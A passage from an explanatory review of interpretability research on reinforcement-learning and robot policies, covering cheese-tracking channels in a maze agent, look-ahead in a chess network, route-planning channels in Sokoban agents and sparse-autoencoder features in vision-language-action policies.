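The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the rest of the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited grid position, even when there was real cheese elsewhere. Each grid position covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction, so the edit specifies a small region rather than an exact square.

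To measure this, Mini and colleagues calculated how likely the policy was to take each step of the direct path to a target:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct moves. If a path has three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, their product is 0.216 and the path probability is the cube root, 0.6. Taking the root lets us compare long and short paths fairly.

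The researchers removed the cheese from the maze and aimed the edit at each open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average path probability was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. The ten extra channels added little, which suggests that they largely duplicate channel 55.

These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. A mouse that made the right move with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3 percent of the time, or 2.6 percent of the time at 0.695. It could still reach the target after a wrong turn, but the path probability doesn't count detours.

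The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top-right corner. In the comments on the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that they could send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time, but they hadn't measured either rate.

Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they didn't find. This is likely, but the edit was also crude. Real cheese produces a pattern of activations in each channel, while the edit changes one value per channel, which the researchers tuned to get a large effect. To separate the two explanations, they could copy the complete pattern in all eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the target square. If the mouse then went there as readily as it goes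 to real cheese, the eleven channels would be enough to produce the full attraction, and the crude edit would explain the shortfall.

### What "cheese" might mean to the network

Each maze square is less than three pixels wide in the network's input image, so the cheese is barely more than a yellow speck. The channels might respond to cheese specifically, to any yellow speck, or to any small object on an open square. The experiments moved the cheese but didn't change its colour or shape or add other objects, so the results would be the same in each case. Recolouring the cheese and adding a yellow square with no reward would help to distinguish these possibilities.

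The channels might also mark the place the mouse is heading for, which in training was usually the cheese or somewhere close to it. In mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, a channel that marks the cheese should still be positive at the cheese, while one that marks the destination should be positive near the corner.

The patching experiments hint that the channels hold the cheese's position rather than a destination. Mini and colleagues found that when the donor's cheese was in the bottom right, the policy usually ignored it and went to the top right. If the channels held a destination, we might expect the mouse to go there. Instead, the policy treated the copied position much as it treats real cheese in an unpromising place. However, the same thing could happen if the channels weakly directed the mouse to the bottom right and the rest of the network pushed it more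 strongly towards the top right.

### A belief or a motive?

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivations". One reader asked in the comments why they didn't say that the channel encoded the agent's belief about where the cheese was. The reader thought this was at least as likely, because moving the cheese would most obviously change that belief.

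Grietzer replied that different channels seem to make the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels only encoded a position, we might expect the later layers to use them in the same way. He therefore saw each channel as a perceptual gate to its own cheese-seeking computation.

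Another of the researchers gave a more philosophical answer, defining "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese when there is any. Changing where the network locates the cheese would then count as changing the motivation. On this view, any motivation must break down into operations that don't look like motivations, so it isn't surprising that part of this one looks like a record of a position.

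The reader agreed that motivations must break down in this way but thought the distinction still mattered for controlling an agent. Editing a belief redirects this mouse because its behaviour is simple. Nobody could reliably predict how a more intelligent agent that makes complicated plans would act after one of its beliefs was changed. The reader would reserve the word "values" for any parts that allow predictable control. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't be practical for controlling a more intelligent agent, but was more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

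By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much of the computation to call a motivation. The reader's description seems better for the channels themselves. Grietzer's observation concerns what later layers do with the channels, and one belief can also lead to different actions in different circumstances. A person who knows where the kitchen is may go there when hungry and avoid it when someone is mopping the floor. The channels' content looks more descriptive ("the cheese is here") than directive ("go here"), although the evidence is far from decisive.

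Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers recorded the whole layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze, while the mouse was at its starting square, and called the difference the cheese vector. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

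The vector did not work at every cheese location, and adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more often. This suggests that it does not control how strongly the network pursues cheese in general. Grietzer hypothesized that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location, while adding it gives the network no new information. In some mazes, but not others, the altered policy behaved just as it would have with no cheese present. The vector changes all 128 channels, so this result isn't specific to the eleven cheese channels.

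A separate study of the same network found channels that look much more like commands. They are in the last convolutional layer, well after the cheese channels. When the cheese was in its training region, high total activation in channel 121 almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was high at a decision square, the mouse still went up in about 95 percent of cases, even though the cheese usually wasn't that way.

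The researcher then put the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of 1,000 mazes, compared with 40 percent before. If the network locates the cheese in its middle layers and turns that location into a direction later, the choice between the cheese and the corner probably happens after the first step and before the second. Neither study traced the connections from the cheese channels to channel 121, so this is still a guess.

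Researchers could test the belief reading directly by training the network further with a penalty for touching the cheese. If a channel records the cheese's position, it should keep tracking the cheese, because the network would need that position to steer the mouse away. If the channel instead attracts the mouse to the cheese, it should weaken or have a different effect. Further training could also change the channels for other reasons, so the researchers would need to compare the result with a network given the same amount of extra training without the penalty.

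### Keys and gems in shared channels

The maze has only one kind of object for the agent to find. A later study used Heist, a game from the same collection in which the agent must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers and looked for channels equivalent to the cheese channels.

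They built a T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activations as the agent walked towards an object at the end of one arm. They then replaced the object with each of the others, keeping the recorded positions the same. The same channels responded to all four objects. Each channel's average activation rose and fell over the walk in nearly the same way for every object, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later layers. The objects differed mainly in the overall level of the activations. They concluded that the network distinguishes the keys and the gem by activation strength rather than by giving each its own channels.

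The Heist results make the name "cheese channel" less certain. Cheese was the only thing worth collecting in the cheese maze, so a channel that responded to anything worth collecting would have passed all the tests there. The results also make the +5.5 edit harder to interpret. In the maze, a larger value seems to give a stronger signal that the cheese is at that position, but in Heist a different value can change which object the agent pursues.

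The researchers changed which object the agent took first by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. They used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without intervention, it took the blue key first in 93 percent of trials. After they added 4.8 to one late layer, it took the green key first in 94 percent. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52 percent. Vectors like the cheese vector gave far less precise control.

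However, activation strength might indicate something other than which object is present. In ordinary play, an agent looking for the red key has already collected the blue and green ones. The researchers also found that average activations jumped each time the agent collected something, and they suspect that adding a positive number works by imitating a later stage of the game. The same activation level could therefore indicate either "red key" or "two keys already collected". Showing the agent a red key with and without the earlier keys still in the maze would help to distinguish the two.

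Negative values also play different roles in the two networks. Turner and colleagues replaced the negative values in channel 55 with a constant, and their edits worked about as well as before, so they concluded that the positive values produced most of the effect. In Heist, strongly negative values marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the researchers set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, the agent always went to the remaining arm. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided any arm with zeroed activations. In this network, these values seem to represent where to go more than what is there.

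The second study shows that researchers can't assume a channel corresponds to only one object when the game contains several. But it used one game and a smaller network, and most of its results come from a single point in training, so it can't show that the cheese channels work the same way.

### Goals that a probe could read but not change

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a less successful attempt to redirect a policy. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Its network was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and a memory of earlier observations. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which of several goals the agent might be pursuing, then used the directions the probes had learned to push its activations towards other goals.

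The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations. The next sensible goal was usually obvious from what the agent could see and what it was carrying. Pushing the activations along the probe directions did not make the agent pursue the other goals.

The raw maze image already shows where the cheese is, so the evidence that the policy uses its cheese channels comes mainly from the patching and editing experiments. The Craftax probes had no equivalent evidence. Steering with them failed, which suggests that the agent didn't use those directions to set its goals, although it may have used others that the probes missed.

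The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent to maximise other rewards, such as one for hunting cows, then transferred some of the changed weights into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy at the new task. They interpret this as a change to reflexes tied to particular goals, and they found no sign of a general planner whose goal they could replace.

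Editing the cheese channels changes where the mouse goes to look for cheese, but nothing in the maze experiments made the policy seek a different kind of object. Its preference for cheese may lie in the weights of the later layers, which the edits left unchanged.

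## Planned moves in chess, Sokoban and recurrent policies

Several studies claim that activations inside a policy represent moves the agent will make later, and that the policy uses these activations to choose its next move. Researchers can test whether a channel tracks the cheese in a maze by moving the cheese and checking whether the channel's activations follow it. They can't do the same with a move the agent will make ten steps from now, because it isn't on the screen, so they can only wait to see whether the agent makes it.

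Accurately predicting a later move from an activation is weak evidence that the activation is part of a plan, because later moves often follow from the present situation. When the ball in Pong is rising towards the agent, the agent will probably move up soon, so a probe could predict the move from a unit that tracks the ball's speed. The agent could use that unit to raise the paddle when the ball rises, without representing a later move. An activation could also be a tendency to act. In a box-pushing game, it might make the agent push right whenever a box reaches a certain square, but have no influence before then. To count as part of a plan, an activation should represent a later move and affect earlier moves because of what the later one would achieve.

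### The third move in a chess puzzle

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network picks a move after processing the position once. The network's developers had trained it to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. It has 15 layers, 109 million parameters and a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

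In one of the chess puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn must capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the checkmate, so a network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move. The semantic claim is that activations on the third move's landing square represent that move.

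Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, because otherwise there would be no single third move to look for.

Patching required a corrupted version of each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. A candidate had to cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10 percent while leaving the weaker network almost unaffected, lowering its log odds for that move (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability) by no more than 0.2. They discarded candidates that made the position much better for the player, because these often just create an even stronger move elsewhere. From the rest, they chose the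 one that changed the weaker network's output least. The weaker network would probably have responded to any change that a simple heuristic could detect.

They then copied the corrupted activations of one square, in one layer, into the run on the original position. This had the largest effect at the altered square in early layers and at the first move's landing square in late layers. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

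Blocking attention heads, which carry information between squares, gave more specific evidence. Some heads follow the way a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" connects squares that a rook could travel between. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information carried away from the third move's landing square by the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles in this test. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. In the example, the network seems to depend on what a rook would do from h4, although no rook is there yet.

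A probe that was given the first move's landing square and trained to predict the third's was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

The best alternative to the interpretation "the third move" is a learned tactical pattern. The network may have learned that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach a certain line, and may mark h4 as part of that pattern without working through the sequence of moves. Comparison with the weaker network would not necessarily expose such a heuristic, because Leela's network has about 280 times as many parameters in which to store heuristics. The results were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The two squares are the same in 83 percent of the selected puzzles, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed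 piece, so some of these components may specialise in sacrifices.

All these interventions removed information and made the right move less likely. A stronger test would insert a different third move and check whether the network switches to the first move that prepares for it. If the network were only matching stored patterns, there would be no reason to expect that switch, especially in positions unlike those in training.

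Look-ahead is also a narrower claim than planning. The network receives each position separately and has no memory, so it must work out its intended third move again after the opponent replies. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, and their puzzles are unusually tactical. Their findings cover only one Leela network, which was no longer the strongest when the paper appeared.

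### Steering a Sokoban agent by its decoded route

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without being given a model of how the game responds to actions. Its network has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each. Their memory is laid out like the board, and they run three rounds of computation, called ticks, before every action.

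Their definition of planning requires more than look-ahead. The agent must form sequences of possible actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

The semantic claim concerns two properties of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never, and researchers can learn the correct answer only by letting the agent finish the level. Linear probes predicted both properties from the 32 activations at a single square far better than similar probes did from the board itself. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

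The probes also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks while the board stayed the same. We would expect this improvement if the network were still working out a route, whereas a fixed reaction to the board would give no obvious reason for it. In some levels, the decoded route first ran into a dead end and then changed to a longer one that worked. These examples are their main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and they are qualitative.

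The test of whether the agent uses the routes involved levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. The agent normally takes the short way. The intervention added the probe's "never" direction to the activations at squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one.

An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. The controls used random directions of similar size. Each figure is an average over five trained or five random probes, tested on 200 levels:

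| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained directions clearly do more than disturb the network. But the results of using random directions to change the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have sent the agent the long way quite often. Apparently it isn't very hard to get the agent to leave the short route.

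The "never" direction, too, could plausibly represent "this square is blocked" or "avoid this square" instead of "I will not go there". An agent with no representation of its later moves would still turn away from a route that looked blocked. The interventions also included squares where the two routes separate, so a tendency to act at those squares could explain part of the success. Altering activations only at squares well beyond the fork would be more informative, because if the agent then chose differently at the fork, the change would have influenced a move made long before the agent reached those squares.

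### A fixed habit and a test of later steps

Networks that solve routing problems show how a heuristic can look like a plan. They build a route through every point in a set, one point at a time. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, found that one such network, POMO, tends to sweep clockwise around its starting point, while another, AM, sweeps anticlockwise. Someone who knew these tendencies could often guess roughly where a route would go several steps later, although neither network would need to represent those steps.

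A linear probe can read information about several future choices from a third network, LEHD. Askari and colleagues designed an intervention to test whether these later choices affect the current one. They made the network take its second choice for the next point and continue the route from there. Then they returned to the original decision and strengthened the activations of points that came two to five steps later on this alternative route, without directly changing those of the network's first or second choice. If the later steps matter, the network should shift towards its second choice.

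They report causal evidence that it uses these representations. Their controls were random directions of the same size and points from other stages of the route. However, points a few steps ahead usually lie close together, so strengthening them might just make that area more attractive. Strengthening points that are equally close but not on the alternative route would distinguish a planned sequence from a general attraction to the area. A similar test in Sokoban could alter squares near a route but not on it.

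### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another Sokoban agent with the same kind of network and could read its routes without probes. The network's three layers have 96 memory channels between them, and many correspond to one direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. The researchers inspected every channel and classed 59 as path channels, which carry the future movements of the boxes or the agent. Of the other 37, some hold the next action or the positions of objects, and the researchers found no clear meaning for 21.

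Their ablation set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the latest observation and the other channels, so it removed only what the channel had carried over from earlier steps. Ablating all the path channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other channels. Ablating only 37 randomly selected path channels, to match the number of other channels, still reduced it by 41.3 percent. The agent therefore relies on information that these channels carry from one step to the next, which an agent reacting only to the current board would not need.

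They also edited activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it would have chosen, and counted successes over 10,000 steps of play:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using probes | 82.5% |
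| Agent movement, using probes | 20.7% |

Interventions succeed most often on channels that carry only the next action, not a plan, as expected for the channels closest to the output. The success rate therefore measures control over the next move, not how well an activation represents a later one, and an activation that encoded only a tendency to act could score close to 100 percent.

Levels in which two boxes cross the same square give better evidence. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. Before the first push, a long-term "box down" channel is active at that square, while the short-term "box down" channel is inactive. The short-term channel becomes active only after the push to the right. The network stores the downward push until the first box has moved, whereas a simple tendency to push down would apply to the first box too.

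### What the weights add

Probes cover only the inputs a researcher tests, and clamping an activation bypasses whatever normally produces it. The weights specify how the network computes the activation on every input. For the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of this computation directly from the weights.

The relevant weights are kernels, small grids of numbers that determine how the activation at one square affects nearby squares in the next round. A simplified corridor of five squares shows how the kernels build a route. The box is on square 1 and the target is on square 5, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4.

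1. The weights that process the image respond to the box and the target. They activate "box right" at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, from which a push would put it on the target.
2. A forward kernel copies the activation one square to the right, from 1 to 2. If the agent pushes the box right from square 1, the box arrives at square 2 and may need another push.
3. A backward kernel copies the activation one square to the left, from 4 to 3. To push the box from square 4, the agent must first get it there.
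4. The forward kernel would also activate square 5, but a negative signal from the target cancels this, and the route stops.

"Box right" is now active at squares 1 to 4, and the two ends have met. Other kernels allow turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight where possible. Channels for different directions also inhibit each other at the same square, and the most active channel suppresses the rest.

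The "box right" kernels spread right and left, and the "box down" kernels spread down and up, along the axis each push would move a box. This helps to distinguish the label "the agent will push a box right from here" from "this is a useful square", because a general marker of useful squares would not be expected to spread along one axis in particular. If a researcher had swapped the names "box right" and "box down", a probe might reveal the mistake by predicting poorly, but the kernels would reveal it because their directions would not match the rules of the game. The kernels encode part of what Taufeeque and colleagues call a transition model, which specifies the result of each action.

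Interpreting the weights still depends on other evidence. The channels don't line up exactly with the board, so the researchers had to estimate a shift of up to two squares for each channel by comparing its activations with positions and later movements. They also displayed averages over many kernels, and not every individual kernel matches the ideal pattern.

The mechanism does lead to predictions they could test. Walls produce negative activations, which should travel back along a blocked route and erase it. They found moments when a route faded next to a negative square and made that square positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones, where negative values also serve other purposes. The kernels also explain why the agent, which had trained on 10 by 10 boards, could solve a zigzag level only up to 15 by 15.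 Activation faded along longer routes, and multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 extended the limit to 25 by 25.

The strongest remaining alternative to the interpretation "planned push" is "how good this push would be", an estimate of value. Taufeeque and colleagues see a resemblance to such an estimate, because positive and negative signals spread along the routes and the network selects the stronger route. One of their experiments partly separates the two interpretations. They gave the network a choice between routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote all but the last two squares of each into its memory. The network chose the longer route, although each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. When the longer route was three squares short of the target and the shorter one was two squares short, it chose the shorter route.

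So the strength of an activation doesn't follow the reward still to come. The network normally finds short routes because they join up sooner, not because it compares their lengths. The label "a route under construction" fits better than "expected reward" and also covers routes that the network briefly represents and then drops. The evidence for "plan" is stronger here than for the chess network, although this network evaluates routes more crudely than the word might suggest. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four other agents they trained separately. They can't yet explain what determines when the agent switches between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes alters the chosen route.

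### A remembered route in a recurrent policy

An agent that repeats the same route many times may store it in a different form. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a 10 by 10 maze while seeing only the 3 by 3 block of squares around them. After reaching the goal, the agent returned to the start of the same maze but kept its memory. Once it had settled on a good route, its hidden state (the list of activations that forms its memory) followed a closed loop, passing through nearly the same values on every trip.

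The semantic claim is that these loops are arranged like the routes, so that similar routes have similar loops. The researchers turned each route into a map that was brightest along the path, and averaged the hidden states around each loop. They then searched for the dimensions of the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the maps. The correlations stayed above 0.7 for ten dimensions. As a control, they constructed hidden states for an untrained network that produced exactly the same actions, and the correlations dropped sharply after three dimensions. Producing the right actions is therefore not enough to explain the match.

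For the intervention, Li and colleagues took the hidden state of an agent that had already settled on its route and placed it in the agent's memory at the start of an episode. They kept or randomised the dimensions that correlated with behaviour, and recorded how long the agent took to settle. The figures are the peaks of the distributions:

| Memory at the start | Steps to settle on a route |
|---|---|
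| Blank | about 250 |
| Complete stored state | about 50 |
| Behaviour-related dimensions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 |
| Behaviour-related dimensions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 |

The behaviour-related dimensions were thus both sufficient and necessary for the head start. Randomising them made the agent about as slow as one with no memory of the maze, but no slower, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues call the other dimensions causally irrelevant to the task. But they also found that the hidden state tends to return to its loop after a disturbance. The network may have restored the randomised dimensions within a few steps, so they could still matter during the rest of the trip. Randomising them again at every step would test this. The experiment covers only one type of maze agent, although the researchers found loops in several other games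 and types of network.

The evidence for calling this a plan is weaker here than in Sokoban. The dimensions could hold the planned route, the position of the goal or a map of the walls, which are closely related in a fixed maze with a fixed start. They could also hold a habit of making the correct turn at each familiar sight. Averaging around the loop makes the dimensions suitable for identifying the agent's route, but not its next move.

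A researcher could separate these meanings by inserting the stored state and then blocking the usual route with a new wall. An agent with only a habit should get stuck or start exploring again. One that remembers where the goal is should keep heading for it through other openings, and one with a map of the walls should take a good detour as soon as it sees the new wall. Even the detour would not show that the agent had planned its later moves, because it could use the map to choose one move at a time. To show that, the researcher would have to find a later move in the hidden state, change it, and see the agent prepare for the new one.

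## Named features in robot and multi-agent policies

The maze researchers found their cheese channels by looking through the 128 channels of one layer. A large robot policy can produce thousands of activations for every small patch of its camera image, so researchers need another way to find candidates. Many now train a second network to extract features, then name them with a fixed rule or a score. They can intervene on a feature and check whether the robot does what they would expect from the name.

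### From a camera image to a movement

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually build one by further training a model that already relates images to text. Each layer has a list of activations for each token, which may be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the upcoming action.

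Two of these policies appear in several studies. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and outputs each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5 has a backbone that processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert that refines random noise in several steps into a short sequence of movements. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks divided into groups called suites.

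### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A policy has to keep track of more things than a layer has activations, so a single activation usually mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a large set of directions, u₁ to uₘ, and rebuilds each list of activations x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Each u has length 1, b is a constant, and each α is the strength of one feature. The strengths are never negative, and most are exactly zero. A standard way to train the autoencoder is to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.

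Suppose a layer has two activations, with values 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild them from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 3 and 4, which sum to 7. If it has also learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can use that alone with a strength of 5. The penalty on the sum of strengths therefore favours a single feature for a combination that occurs often.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately and still lose information the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's layer 16 activations with a reconstruction that captured 99.9 percent of their variance, and the success rate fell from 68 percent to zero. They suggest that small errors change which of the 256 action values OpenVLA picks, and that these mistakes build up as the robot moves. π0.5 still succeeded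 in at least 95 percent of attempts with reconstructed activations in any layer they tested.

### A rule for names

The features have no names after training, so a person usually looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what those inputs have in common. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rule instead. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a layer of OpenVLA that has 4,096 activations per token. About 40 to 50 features were active at a time.

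Before examining any features, they listed possible names of two kinds. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the next action, such as "move up". They then calculated two figures for each pairing of a feature with a concept:

- Precision is the share of the feature's activations that occur when the concept is true.
- Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active.

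Naming a feature required a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 activations. If several concepts qualified, the feature was named after the one with the highest recall. The name then had to meet the same thresholds on episodes that were not used to choose it, including episodes from a task the autoencoder had not been trained on.

Ahmed and colleagues used the rule to name many features in OpenVLA, but it yielded no names when they applied it to individual neurons, random directions or an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the policy. They also tested whether features with names such as "basket" respond to the object's usual place in the image rather than to the object itself. In π0.5, the basket feature had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 for a prediction from image position alone.

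The recall threshold is very low, however. A feature could qualify for the name "move left" even if it is inactive during 95 percent of leftward moves. Many concepts also occur together in the test episodes, which are ordinary attempts at the tasks. A feature named "bowl grasped" might respond to any closed gripper if the gripper rarely closes on anything but a bowl.

### Clamping a feature to test its name

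To check the decision concepts, Ahmed and colleagues clamped one feature at 1.5 times its highest value in training data throughout each rollout of OpenVLA on the new task. They used six to eight starting positions per suite and counted how often the arm moved in the named direction. If no feature had qualified for the name, they clamped the best match for the concept, provided its precision was above one half.

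These are six of the 14 cases. The letters x and y are horizontal axes, and each figure is the share of steps in the named direction:

| Suite and direction | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Random direction | Sum of the concept's named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, +x | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Spatial, −x | 8% | 99% | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| Spatial, down | 34% | 68% | 33% | 40% | 100% |
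| Object, down | 35% | 54% | 20% | 31% | 100% |
| Goal, +y | 0% | 97% | 8% | 1% | 100% |
| Goal, up | 14% | 100% | 10% | 6% | 100% |

In 12 of the 14 cases, the clamp raised the share from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. In the other two, both downward moves, a single feature had a partial effect and the sum of the named features had a full effect. Clamping other features equally hard did little, so a general disturbance can't explain the movements.

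The result for −x on the Spatial suite is odd, because one feature moved the arm on 99 percent of steps but the sum of the features with that name moved it on only 20 percent. This suggests that features can share a name without pushing the arm in the same direction. The clamping experiments covered only decision concepts, so precision and recall are still the only evidence for names such as "bowl grasped".

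### A name with the wrong sign

In the same test on π0.5, the arm moved along the axis in the feature's name but in the opposite direction. Clamping the feature named "+x" cut the share of steps towards +x from 36 to 6 percent, while clamping random features gave 48 percent.

Ahmed and colleagues then calculated the gradient of the action, which is the direction in activation space that increases movement towards +x fastest. All nine named features they tested pointed slightly against the gradient for their own decision, as did the summed directions of their groups and four probes trained on labelled examples. The cosines ranged from −0.08 to −0.26, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles. Because the probes showed the same pattern, Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the inversion comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not from an error in naming the features.

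The probes are good evidence that the autoencoder didn't cause the inversion. Whether the name is in error depends on what it claims. Suppose that two units prepare a movement of size s, with h₁ = s and h₂ = 2s, and that

movement = 3h₁ − h₂

When s is 1, the movement is 3 − 2 = 1. The second unit perfectly predicts movement towards +x, but clamping it at 4 changes the movement to 3 − 4 = −1. "The arm is about to move towards +x" accurately describes when this unit is active, but "Command to move towards +x" would be wrong, because the unit reduces movement in that direction.

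Something like this could happen in π0.5 because the action expert receives its own draft of the movement at each refinement step. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that 57 to 59 percent of the variance in the expert's activations at the last step reflected the action it was generating. They warn that a feature's name at that step mixes the decision with the draft. At the first step, when the draft is still noise, no feature qualified for a name. A feature that responds when the draft already moves far towards +x might reduce how much more the network moves it in that direction. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by changing the draft and the feature separately.

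The naming rule would also have missed the features that control the movement best. Of the 20 features most aligned with the gradient for +x, 14 had "−x" as their best-matching concept, with a precision of only 4 to 37 percent. Clamping one of them raised the share of steps towards +x from 36 to 100 percent, and the robot no longer completed any tasks.

### Explaining failures with the names

Ahmed and colleagues developed the names to explain why a robot fails. Their monitor raises an alarm when the named features behave differently than in successful attempts. In simulated tasks with π0.5, it caught 99 percent of failures, with false alarms in 3 percent of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95 percent, with false alarms in 6 percent. These results don't test the names, because the monitor would work equally well if someone swapped the names.

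The explanations, which depend on the names, were less successful. A language model turned the record of named features into a short diagnosis of each failure, and it identified the correct type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy mainly to gaps in the list of concepts.

When the robot tried to put a lid on a pot, features named for holding the lid were briefly active although it had never grasped the lid. The policy may have wrongly represented the lid as held (misrepresentation in Harding's sense), or the features may have the wrong name. Silencing the features at those moments would help decide between these explanations. If the robot then reached for the lid again, the false signal had probably stopped it from trying.

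### Features that change at important moments

Jin and colleagues started from the robot's behavior. They looked for moments when the gripper's path changed, such as when it reached an object, and grouped similar moments from different attempts into events. A feature scored highly if its activation spiked, rose or fell around these events, and scored zero if it was always strongly active.

They then set one feature at a time to zero for whole rollouts, and compared the event-aligned features with the most active features and with random ones. These are the average success rates for some of the layers:

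| Part of the policy | No ablation | Event-aligned | Most active over the task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

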